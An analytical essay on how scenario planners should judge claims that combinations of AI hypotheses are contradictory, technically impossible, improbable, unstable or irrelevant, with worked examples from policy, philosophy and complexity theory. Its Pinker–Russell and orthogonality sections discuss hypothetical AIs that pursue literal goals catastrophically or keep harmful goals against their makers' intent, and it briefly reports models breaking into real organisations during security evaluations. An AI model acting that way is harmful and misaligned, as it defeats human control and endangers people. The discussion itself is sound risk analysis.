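# When a combination of AI hypotheses is called contradictory or impossible, and how to judge such claims

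## What a joint AI scenario is and why some are struck out

A joint AI scenario describes a possible future by combining several claims about artificial intelligence, such as how fast the technology improves, how strictly governments control it and whether it comes to match human ability. Governments, companies and research institutes write such scenarios to test their plans against more than one future. Analysts usually strike out some of the possible combinations as inconsistent, implausible or impossible, and nobody then plans for those futures. These three labels mean different things, and an analyst needs different grounds for each.

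Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes how analysts at the oil company Shell developed the best-known form of scenario planning in the 1970s, when they could not tell where the energy market was going. On Johansen's account, a scenario, unlike a forecast, only has to be possible given certain assumptions about the world, not probable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, thinks the approach suits AI well because neither AI experts nor trained forecasters have predicted AI reliably.

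Researchers combine claims about the future because the implications of one claim can depend on another. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) illustrates this with a thought experiment about the atomic bomb. People in the 1930s who knew only that physics allowed a bomb could hardly have foreseen Hiroshima or the Cold War. They would also have needed to consider the bomb's likely date together with where the nations were heading. If the same weapon had arrived in the early 1930s, amid the Depression and the rise of Hitler, the rest of the century would have gone very differently. Convergence Analysis gives an example from AI. A late arrival of human-level AI may look safer when timing is considered alone, but an early arrival might be better if it turns out to be easy to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

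### Hypotheses and the space they span

A *hypothesis* is one claim about the future that can take two or more exclusive values. Here are three, each with two values:

- Progress is fast if AI systems improve at least as quickly up to 2030 as they did from 2024 to 2026, and slow otherwise.
- Rules are strict if the law in the leading AI countries forbids developers to train the most capable systems without a licence, and loose otherwise.
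- Human-level AI exists if, by the end of 2030, some system does virtually every cognitive task at least as well as a human expert. Otherwise it does not.

A *joint scenario* takes one value from each hypothesis, and the *scenario space* is the set of all joint scenarios that the hypotheses allow. Three hypotheses with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint scenarios.

| | Progress | Rules | Human-level AI by 2030 |
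|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | strict | yes |
| 2 | fast | strict | no |
| 3 | fast | loose | yes |
| 4 | fast | loose | no |
| 5 | slow | strict | yes |
| 6 | slow | strict | no |
| 7 | slow | loose | yes |
| 8 | slow | loose | no |

An *exclusion* is the act of deleting one of these rows, on whatever ground.

Each further yes/no hypothesis doubles the number of joint scenarios, so six give 64 and nine give 512. For hypotheses with more than two values, the total is the product of the numbers of values, so nine hypotheses with four values each give 262,144. According to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) began in 2023 with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The new edition has six uncertainties, which give 64 combinations of the extremes alone and 15,625 if every point of its five-point scales is used.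 Convergence Analysis gives two more examples. Hua and Belfield, writing on European competition law, chose hypotheses with 486 combinations, and Kilian and colleagues, writing on the risks of advanced AI, listed 14 hypotheses with 15,116,544.

### Why analysts cut the space down

Sixty-four scenarios for 2030 are too many for a minister to read. Johansen cites the scenario planner van der Heijden, who argued for a limit of four because decision-makers cannot deal systematically with more. GO-Science has twice chosen five. For its 2023 set, it tested each outcome against every other and eliminated the combinations it judged "implausible or incoherent", which left 13 of the 32. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The other eight had also passed the coherence test, and were dropped only to keep the set to five.

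The other reason for striking out combinations is that some look absurd. Row 5 of the table, for example, combines slow progress, strict rules and human-level AI, and a reader may well feel that such a world makes no sense. The reader may be right, but the feeling alone doesn't show whether anything is wrong with the row, or what it is.

If analysts wrongly exclude a combination, no one plans for it, as Britain learned in 2020. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the government's risk assessors had consistently used only two scenarios for infectious disease in humans: an influenza pandemic, and a new disease other than influenza that spread on a much smaller scale. These scenarios can be described by two hypotheses, one about the kind of disease (influenza or another) and one about its reach (pandemic or limited). The assessors had no entry for a pandemic of a disease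 other than influenza, which is what Covid-19 was.

Nobody had shown the missing combination to be impossible. The assessors accepted a scenario only if it met certain criteria, including a threshold of likelihood and a requirement that it represent the consequences well, but a future that fails both can still happen. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the Inquiry's findings on what followed. Officials had held no exercises for mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdown before the pandemic. The Inquiry also found that the government could and should have assessed the risk of a new pathogen on a pandemic scale beforehand. Wrongly keeping a combination takes up some of the reader's attention, which is a small harm compared with this lack of preparation.

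### Five verdicts

Analysts who strike out a joint scenario may mean at least five different things, and published studies often mix several of them. For example, in *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) started from nine yes/no hypotheses and discarded the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

A joint scenario is *contradictory* when the definitions of its hypotheses alone make it false. For example, the United States might require a licence to train any large AI model, or it might let anyone train any model without one, but both cannot be true on the same date, whatever we discover about AI.

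A combination can also be *technically impossible* without being contradictory. The obstacle is then mathematics, the laws of nature, or the limits of what people can build by a stated date with stated resources. One example is an AI service that runs only on computers in London and replies to users in Sydney within ten milliseconds. The two descriptions don't contradict each other, but no engineer can deliver the service, because light would take about forty milliseconds to travel one way, even in a straight line through the earth.

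An *improbable* combination has a low probability given the evidence, though it breaks no definition or law. An example is the five largest AI companies all going bankrupt in the same week, for unrelated reasons, during an investment boom. People usually estimate the probability of a combination by asking how probable one part is given the other. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) for such an estimate. The question was how probable it is that AI progress would speed up more than threefold after AI matched the best human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Multiplying the answer by the probability of the condition gives the probability of the whole combination, or P(A and B) = P(A)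 × P(B given A).

How improbable a scenario must be before planners can ignore it depends on its consequences. British officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% in any given year but still ranked it as the government's highest risk, because they reckoned it could kill 750,000 people.

An *unstable* combination is a transitional state, which can occur but tends to turn into something else. Suppose a software company lets AI write nearly all its code and requires an employee to read every line. Both practices can last for months. But if the AI's output keeps growing and the staff does not, unread code piles up until the managers relax the rule or slow the AI down. GO-Science allows for such changes in its own set of scenarios, where the real future may pass from one to another.

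Finally, analysts may leave out a combination because it is *irrelevant to the decision* they are informing. GO-Science deliberately left largely benign futures out of its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) because it wanted hard cases on which policy makers could test their ideas. It said the omission did not mean that a more positive future was implausible. In the 2026 edition, GO-Science added Augmented Growth, a scenario with an economic boom and mostly secure systems, to balance risks with opportunities. Analysts can reverse this kind of exclusion without learning anything new about AI.

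Behind each verdict lies a different question, and evidence that settles one of them may have no bearing on the next.

| Verdict | Question | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Can the hypotheses all be true, given what their words mean? | The definitions and a deduction from them |
| Technically impossible | Could anyone bring this about, by the stated date and with the stated resources? | A theorem, a law of nature, or figures on what people can build |
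| Improbable | How likely is it? | Past frequencies, tested models, forecasts |
| Unstable | Once it exists, will it last? | A mechanism that pushes it towards another state, and some idea of the speed |
| Irrelevant to the decision | Would taking it into account change what the decision-maker does? | The decision-maker's aims and options |

A forecast that two hypotheses have a one-in-a-million chance of both being true doesn't show that they contradict each other, and a proof that they are compatible doesn't show how probable they are. Some recent work keeps several of these tests separate. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a formal framework for strategic scenarios, has separate filters for consistency, feasibility and plausibility. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026), which describes two possible futures for the software trade, checks its scenarios separately for plausibility,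 consistency and relevance.

### Formal, empirical and normative constraints

An older division comes from general morphological analysis, the method that GO-Science used. Its practitioners start from a grid of hypotheses and their values. In a step called cross-consistency assessment, they judge the values pair by pair and remove the combinations that do not fit together. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, sorts the grounds for calling a pair incompatible into three types and illustrates them with examples from client projects.

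A *formal* constraint is based on the relations between concepts. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, the option of building only in the largest cities contradicted the option of giving everyone in the country shelter of the same quality. An *empirical* constraint is based on knowledge of the world, including the present state of technology. For example, engineers can reduce the damage that earthquakes do, but they cannot yet prevent earthquakes. A *normative* constraint concerns what people ought to do, either as good practice or as ethics. Swedish fire chiefs told Ritchey's group that it was possible to give specialised equipment to every rescue service, but that it was bad policy to do so without the necessary training.

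In Ritchey's scheme, a pair can be marked with an X for any of the three types of constraint, and the X removes every combination that contains the pair. The fire chiefs' pair got an X even though they had just said it was possible. This is why Ritchey warns against confusing the types. He doesn't want people to use spurious logic or invented facts in place of an honest ethical objection, or to pass off ideology as evidence. In an AI study, an analyst would make this mistake by marking a future where AI systems command weapons as impossible because the analyst thought it reckless. Ritchey adds that formal contradictions are usually only a small part of the constraints in a model, so an X usually records a judgement about facts or values.

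His types only partly match the five verdicts. The formal type is contradiction. The empirical type covers both the impossible and the highly improbable, which a planner has good reason to separate. Instability has no type of its own, because the pairwise judgement does not involve causes or direction. Irrelevance is closest to the normative type, though someone can judge a future irrelevant without objecting to it.

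Johansen's own study shows how much this difference can matter. He and a group of experts listed possible threats to Norway's security in a grid of 768 combinations and kept 12. One pair they marked inconsistent combined a state actor with military control of the whole of Norway. Johansen grants that the pair makes sense in general, but the group excluded it because it saw Russia as the only candidate and judged that Russia lacked the forces to do it, then or in the foreseeable future. On his account, overthrowing the Norwegian government would require the same control, so the group also excluded every combination with that goal, a quarter of the grid. The matrix labels the pair "inconsistent" because of an estimate of one country's army, and such an estimate can go out of date. Ritchey asks analysts to write down the reason for each mark as they make it, unless the reason is obvious, because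 they will soon forget it and their clients will ask.

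## Logical contradiction and what it takes to prove one

A joint scenario is contradictory if there is no possible situation in which all its hypotheses are true. A situation counts as possible here if someone can describe it without asserting and denying the same thing, even if it would break a law of physics. For example, a car that travels faster than light is possible in this sense, but a car that is both moving and stationary relative to the same road at the same moment is not.

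The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* defines a set of statements as inconsistent if it includes both a statement and its denial, or if we can deduce such a pair from it. It calls a set consistent if all the statements can be true at the same time, whether or not they are actually true or even plausible.

### Derivation and witness

Hypotheses contradict each other if there is no possible situation in which all of them are true. Nobody can check every possible situation, so proving a contradiction means deriving both a statement and its denial from the definitions of the hypotheses. Proving that hypotheses are compatible is usually much easier, because it takes only one witness, which is a coherent description or a real case in which all of them hold. A real case is safer, since an invented description may contain an unnoticed contradiction.

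The two options from Ritchey's study of Sweden's bomb shelters are a true contradiction, and the derivation is short:

1. The state builds shelters only in the largest cities.
2. People who live elsewhere therefore get no shelter, while people in those cities do.
3. So the two groups do not get the same shelter quality.
4. But the policy gives everyone the same shelter quality.

Step 2 doesn't rely on a separate fact about Sweden, that some Swedes live outside the largest cities. This is already part of what "only largest cities" means, because planners who choose that option mean to build there and not in the other places where people live. The two options contradict each other whatever we learn about bombs or budgets.

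Ritchey marks a second pair in the same model, "no geographical priority" and "all take the same risk", as contradictory. This case is weaker because it depends on his assumption that an enemy would choose where to drop the bombs. If the enemy concentrated on cities, evenly spread shelters would leave city dwellers in more danger than farmers. If the bombs fell evenly over the country, the same shelters might leave everyone at equal risk. The definitions alone don't rule out the pair, so it is not a contradiction in the strict sense.

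The hypotheses of slow progress, strict rules and human-level AI by 2030 don't contradict each other, because there is a possible story in which all three are true. Suppose that at the end of 2026 the best AI systems fall just short of human experts on a handful of tasks. In 2027 the leading AI countries forbid anyone to train the most capable systems without a licence, and they license three companies. Improvement slows to half its earlier pace, but the remaining gap is small and one of the companies closes it in 2029. This story may be very unlikely, but that doesn't make the combination contradictory.

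Failing to prove a claim does not prove its opposite. An analyst who cannot think of a case in which all the hypotheses hold has not shown that the combination is contradictory, and that failure alone does not justify giving it a probability of zero. Ritchey warns that clients will ask why a rejected pair is impossible, and will also ask for an example of a pair that the analysts have kept.

### Bridging premises

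A reader who found that combination absurd was probably assuming that AI still has a long way to go, so that only fast progress could get it there by 2030. This is a bridging premise, a factual assumption that must be added for the hypotheses to conflict.

Philosophers of religion have argued at length about such added premises. In *Evil and Omnipotence*, Mackie (1955) claimed that three beliefs common among theologians are inconsistent: God is omnipotent, God is wholly good, and evil exists. He granted that the contradiction does not arise immediately, and he added two principles to derive it, which Sterba (2024) lists as separate premises. The first is that a good thing always eliminates evil as far as it can, and the second is that there are no limits to what an omnipotent thing can do. Together they imply that a good and omnipotent being would eliminate evil completely, which contradicts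 the existence of evil.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga replied by describing a situation in which all three beliefs could be true. In it, God values creatures who choose freely between right and wrong, but even an omnipotent being cannot give them this freedom and also guarantee that they always choose what is right. A good God might then allow some evil for the sake of the freedom. Plantinga did not need to show that this is God's actual reason. If the story is coherent, the three beliefs are compatible and at least one of Mackie's principles can be false.

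Mackie presented his principles as something close to rules about the meaning of "good", "evil" and "omnipotent". If they were part of the meaning, the contradiction would be logical. When an analyst adds a premise, we should ask whether it is part of the definitions or a claim about the world. For example, people who say that fast AI progress is incompatible with constrained development usually need a premise about how much the constraints slow developers.

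The logic is the same in every case. Let A and B be two hypotheses and C the bridging premise. A derivation of a contradiction from all three shows that they cannot all be true, but it does not show which is false. If A and B are both true, C must be false, and this puts a ceiling on the probability of the combination:

P(A and B) ≤ P(not C)

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that AI cannot reach human level by 2030 without fast progress. The analyst should then give the combination of slow progress and human-level AI by 2030 a probability of at most 10%. That may be a good reason to spend less time on the combination. But the 10% limit rises if new evidence makes the first claim less certain, whereas no evidence can make a contradiction possible.

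### Vague terms, missing dates and missing actors

Hypotheses can also seem to contradict each other because they leave out details such as the date or country. "AI companies need no licence" and "AI companies need a licence" can both be true if the first describes 2026 and the second describes 2029, or if they describe different countries. Adding the date and country to each hypothesis shows whether they really contradict each other.

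Vague terms can also make consistent positions look contradictory. Morris (2018) reported in *Fortune* that the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had said Elon Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the threat from AI. Musk answered that Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as the software in a car, and general AI. Musk's warnings about AI and his work on self-driving cars look inconsistent only if "AI" means the same thing in both cases. Even then, proving a contradiction would require the further premise that people never build what they fear.

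Vagueness can hide a contradiction as well. Mackie complained that some thinkers restrict God's power when they explain evil but go on using the word "omnipotent" as if they had restricted nothing. A scenario writer makes the same mistake if "strict rules" means compulsory licences on one page and a voluntary code on the next. Ritchey finds that when a group first tries to compare its hypotheses, it usually discovers that some of its concepts are too vague, and often that members have understood the same term in very different ways. He calls the comparison a "garbage detector" and expects the group to redefine its terms before going on.

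### Three hypotheses that fit only two at a time

Sometimes every pair of hypotheses is compatible but the whole set is not. Suppose three AI labs are compared on the same test at the end of 2028. The hypotheses are that lab A scores higher than lab B, B scores higher than C, and C scores higher than A.

The claims "A leads B", "B leads C" and "C leads A" cannot all be true, although any two of them can. If A scores 90, B scores 80 and C scores 70, the first two claims are true, and reassigning the same scores makes either of the other pairs true. But if A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's, so C cannot lead A. Someone who checks only pairs, as in cross-consistency assessment, will miss the contradiction.

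The result depends on the definition of "leads". Suppose it means "does better on at least two of three tests", and the labs finish in this order:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | A | B | C |
| Science | B | C | A |
| Law | C | A | B |

A now beats B in programming and law, B beats C in programming and science, and C beats A in science and law. All three hypotheses are true in this table, which proves that they don't contradict each other.

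### Pinker's "self-refuting" catastrophes

Pinker has also accused people who fear an AI catastrophe of contradicting themselves. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), discusses stories in which an AI pursues a goal far too literally. In one, an AI floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. In another, an AI told to make paper clips turns everything within reach into them, including human bodies. Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on people who are both gifted and stupid, and on an AI that is both as well. Half of his argument pairs two hypotheses about the people, and the other half pairs two about the AI.

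*The builders*

- B1: People are skilled enough to design an all-knowing and all-powerful AI.
- B2: They give it control of the universe without testing how it works.

*The AI*

- A1: The AI is brilliant enough to work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains.
- A2: It wreaks havoc because it misunderstands what people want in elementary ways.

B1 is about skill and B2 is about caution, so neither negates the other. To derive a contradiction, Pinker needs a bridging premise (B3) that anyone skilled enough to build such an AI is careful enough to test it before handing over control.

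B3 is a generalisation about people, and similar generalisations have failed for other technologies. Pinker himself gives an example in a debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He blames the Chernobyl accident on "Soviet bungling", yet the Soviet Union had the skill to build nuclear reactors. There may also be an example from AI. In 2026 a leading developer disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. B1 and B2 also don't specify who "they" are. One company might build the system carefully and sell it to another that hurriedly connects it to a power grid.

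The catastrophe could happen even if nobody skipped the tests. Russell points out that Intel tested the Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. He expects testing a very powerful AI to be much harder, because the testers would have to anticipate every way it could use the world to reach its objective. Careful builders could therefore hand over control to a faulty system, so proving B2 false would not make the scenario contradictory.

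The other half also needs a bridging premise, A3: anything brilliant enough to do what A1 describes will also understand what people mean and act accordingly. Pinker offers something like this as a definition. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", and that so is the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context.

If we accept this definition, an intelligent AI cannot make the blunders in A2. But the scenarios require only an AI that is very good at finding ways to reach its goal, and changing the definition of "intelligent" does not make such an AI any less possible. Russell objects that Pinker uses the word to mean behaving as we would wish, and that the difficulty is then how to build an AI that behaves that way.

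A3 also conflates understanding what people want with wanting it oneself. A good fraudster understands what his victims want without wanting it for them. Similarly, an AI could know that its makers never meant it to turn them into paper clips and do it anyway, because its goal is to have as many paper clips as possible. It would have misunderstood nothing, so the catastrophe does not require A2.

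### Intelligence and goals

This reply relies on the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a very complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a real system a particular goal.

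Pinker accepts the main idea. In the extract he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and in the debate he calls what you want and how to get it "logically independent questions". He uses this to reject the fear that a clever machine must want to dominate us, and I think he is right. But by the same reasoning, intelligence does not bring a desire to do what people meant either, so A3 conflicts with Pinker's own view.

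Müller and Cannon (2021) make a more careful version of the complaint in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that superintelligent AI would escape human control assumes a general intelligence like ours, only greater, while the claim that intelligence can go with any goal assumes only skill at reaching a given goal. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them, so Müller and Cannon expect that a general intelligence could too. If they are right, a popular argument for the risk fails, but its conclusion could still be true. They accept that AI with only the narrower kind of intelligence could do very significant damage.

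They also list four ways in which a superintelligent AI might keep a terrible goal: it cannot reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but does not act on the new ones. The definitions of superintelligence and goals rule out the first and last of these, as Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. An AI that could not reflect on its goals would lack an ability that humans have, so it would not be superintelligent. An AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve, so it cannot adopt new goals and fail to act on them.

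The other two remain possible. Häggström imagines a paper-clip maker that considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for judging what is better is the number of paper clips. Keeping its present goal will normally produce more of them, so it keeps the goal.

An AI can sometimes serve its current goal better by changing it. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy a paper-clip maker and every paper clip it finds, but offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips if the paper-clip maker changes its goal. Changing the goal then produces more paper clips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss cases in which an AI's surroundings lead it to change its goal. They say that these cases refute only a strong form of the orthogonality thesis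 and leave a weak form intact. The weak form is enough to answer a charge of contradiction, because a witness requires only one set of surroundings in which the AI keeps its bad goal.

Häggström also says that great intelligence would rule out a terrible goal only if an objectively true morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and any such agent that knew it would act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three were true, they would not guarantee our safety, because the true morality might favour replacing us with beings who feel more pleasure. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but he doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his defence of the paper-clip maker is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a superintelligent AI can have a stable goal of that kind.

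### What remains as a claim about likelihood

Pinker still has a reasonable case if he argues that these catastrophes are unlikely rather than contradictory. Engineers usually test their products, and they rarely design for one goal alone. As he says in the debate, a car has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He also argues that an AI would have to learn about the physical world through experiments, which take time, so it would probably make visible mistakes before it became all-powerful.

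Russell does not think that giving an AI several goals solves the problem, because however many we give it, they add up to a single ranking of possible futures, and we will have left something out. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, for example, but many people would be upset if an AI changed it. Russell expects a powerful AI to push whatever we left out to extremes whenever this helps it achieve the goals we listed. His argument makes the danger more plausible, but we can't tell from it how probable the danger is.

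Russell and Pinker are closer on the probability of catastrophe than their argument suggests. Russell does not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI will destroy us, because he expects early warnings, followed by either a solution or strong restrictions on further development. Pinker speaks of "potentially infinitesimal risks". Häggström puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

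An estimate of this kind must also account for the number of builders. Suppose each company able to build a very powerful AI has a 95% chance of testing it properly. With one company, the chance of careless testing is 5%. With ten companies that act independently, the chance that at least one tests carelessly is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. These figures are invented, and careless testing doesn't necessarily lead to catastrophe. But even someone who trusts most AI developers should not be confident that all of them will be careful.

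## Technical impossibility and its different strengths

Some obstacles that make a joint scenario technically impossible are much firmer than others. The table lists four kinds, from strongest to weakest.

| Obstacle | Example of what it rules out | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | One program that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever delete a file | Only an error in the proof, or a case outside its assumptions |
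| Laws of nature | A reply from London to Sydney within ten milliseconds | A discovery that changes physics |
| Engineering by a date | A chip factory that starts production a month after the company chooses the site | A later date or a better method |
| Resources | Training a model in a week on a tenth of the chips it needs | More chips, electricity, money or time |

The first example follows from Rice's theorem, one of several dozen results that Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected in *Impossibility Results in AI*. They define an impossibility theorem as a proof that nobody can solve a problem as described. A small change to the description may make the problem solvable. Rice's theorem means that regulators cannot have a perfect checker for all AI programs, but they could still check the fifty systems on the market or ban every program they cannot verify. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude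 that theorems of this kind rule out complete guarantees of security, which is weaker than ruling out security. They also found that some theorems are too specific, or make too many unstated assumptions, to apply widely. For example, they describe a proof that AI is uncontrollable as less than rigorous and valid only "under degenerate conditions".

### The claim that machine learning cannot reach human level

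*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-level AI by machine learning, in which a program learns from examples, is computationally intractable. If the proof is correct, four of the eight joint scenarios in the report's opening table would be out of reach, at least by machine learning, because they include human-level AI by 2030.

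A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. A method that needs 2<sup>n</sup> steps soon becomes impractical as n grows, taking about a million steps when n is 20 and about 10<sup>30</sup> when n is 100. A method that needs n² steps takes 10,000 when n is 100.

The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves like a person. Ingenia can draw any number of examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. A string of n binary digits describes the situation. Of all the possible behaviours, B, only some, B<sub>s</sub>, are human-like in situation s. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a set limit, for which

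Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by a fixed power of n. Ingenia also doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

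Ingenia also has advantages that no real engineer has. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, and that this program may run quickly. They claim only that Ingenia cannot find it in a realistic time. Because real engineers have worse data, van Rooij and colleagues reason that the real task must be at least as hard.

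Their proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in the puzzle pairs a string of n digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. The solver knows that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, and the proof derives a contradiction from his result:

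1. Suppose there is a tractable method for Ingenia's task.
2. Give this method the puzzle's examples, treating each string as a situation and each single digit as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
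5. This procedure solves the puzzle tractably, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So there is no tractable method for Ingenia's task.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call current systems "decoys".

### The disputed step

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the error is in step 2. Ingenia's method only had to learn from examples of human behaviour. The puzzle's examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, and most such patterns have nothing to do with people. A method could therefore succeed with human behaviour and fail with the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction.

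Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. When people play chess, for example, their moves follow the rules. A cryptographic hash function scrambles data so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn the pattern, but nobody has shown that people behave like that. Even if no method can learn every possible pattern of behaviour, one may still be able to learn the patterns people actually follow.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to tasks other than learning human behaviour. The mathematics would be the same if the examples were photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The proof would then show that training a program to label the photographs is intractable, but researchers trained one in 2012. It would also show that no program can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, though this is easy to learn.

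The appendix to the proof does require a method that works "regardless of the distribution", that is, whatever pattern the examples follow. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can succeed on this reading. But the proof then concerns learning every pattern that a fast program could produce. Specialists have long known that this is infeasible, and human-level AI may not require it. This reading also undermines the claim that real engineers face a task at least as hard as Ingenia's. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than theirs, but having to handle every pattern makes it harder, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

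Repairing the proof requires a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has yet. It also requires considering a learning method's inductive biases, which are the assumptions built into it. For example, researchers believe that the networks which first succeeded on ImageNet learn photographs easily because their structure suits photographs. Pointing to some part of human behaviour that is certainly unlearnable doesn't help much. For example, a program cannot learn to predict messages that people encrypt with a secret random key, but another human couldn't predict them either.

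Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. It shows that the proof doesn't rule out human-level AI, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is feasible. Guerzhoy says nobody has proved that human behaviour can be learned in a realistic time.

### From "hard in general" to "impossible by 2030"

Even a sound proof of intractability would not by itself rule out human-level AI by 2030. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest about a neural network with only three computing units. They showed that, on a standard assumption, it is intractable to decide whether any settings of this network classify a given list of examples correctly. Yet engineers routinely train networks with many millions of settings. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the worst case, because the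 examples engineers meet in practice can be much easier.

The theorem still shows that even if a network could do a task with the right settings, we have no general reason to expect engineers to find those settings with realistic resources. This supports the more modest part of van Rooij and colleagues' case against people who call human-level AI inevitable, which is that its inevitability does not follow from the premise that the brain computes. Showing that human-level AI is impossible is much harder.

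Intractability is also a claim about growth. It means that the number of steps eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, but it doesn't determine the number for any particular n. To exclude human-level AI by 2030 on this ground, an analyst would need three numbers that the proof doesn't provide: how many digits it takes to describe a human situation, how many steps the best method needs at that length, and how many steps computers will be able to perform by then.

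Arguments from intractability usually also rely on an unproven assumption, written P ≠ NP. Roughly, it means that some problems are intractable to solve even though proposed solutions are tractable to check. Most specialists believe it. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues that if human beings arose by a purely physical process, and producing beings with human language is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in the accident. However, Ingenia must learn from examples of human behaviour, which evolution did not do. The argument is therefore much stronger against the view that every route to a human-like mind is intractable than against the view that only Ingenia's route is.

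*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the more sweeping claim that human-level general intelligence in machines is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that engineers would need to model. A common reply is that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do anything a brain does. The essay argues that this reply establishes nothing. But even if the reply fails, the claim still needs the bridging premise that engineers cannot produce general intelligence without an adequate mathematical model of a system that has it. Engineers did not need a complete model of human vision to build programs that label photographs. General intelligence may be different, but that is an engineering question that no theorem has settled.

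### A budget for one training run

Limits on resources are the weakest of the four obstacles, but they are often the easiest to check. Suppose an analyst is considering two hypotheses about 2027:

- The largest site for training AI has 1 gigawatt (GW) of electric power.
- A company completes a training run of 10<sup>29</sup> operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication.

These hypotheses don't contradict each other. Whether they conflict in practice depends on the technology, so the analyst makes some round assumptions. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and networking. It can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but the training run uses only 40% of this capacity. The company trains on one site for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The largest possible run is then easy to work out:

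- Number of chips: 10<sup>9</sup> watts ÷ 1,400 watts ≈ 714,000
- Useful operations per second: 714,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>20</sup>
- Operations in 100 days: 2.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>

The planned run is about 40 times larger than this, so the combination is impossible on these assumptions. A modest error in one of the figures would not change that. Even if the chips operated at full capacity all the time, the company would still fall short by a factor of 16.

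A large enough change to any one of the assumptions does remove the conflict:

| Change | Amount needed if everything else stays the same |
|---|---|
| More time | About 11 years instead of 100 days |
| More power | About 40 GW, on one site or several |
| Better chips | About 40 times as many operations from the same electricity |

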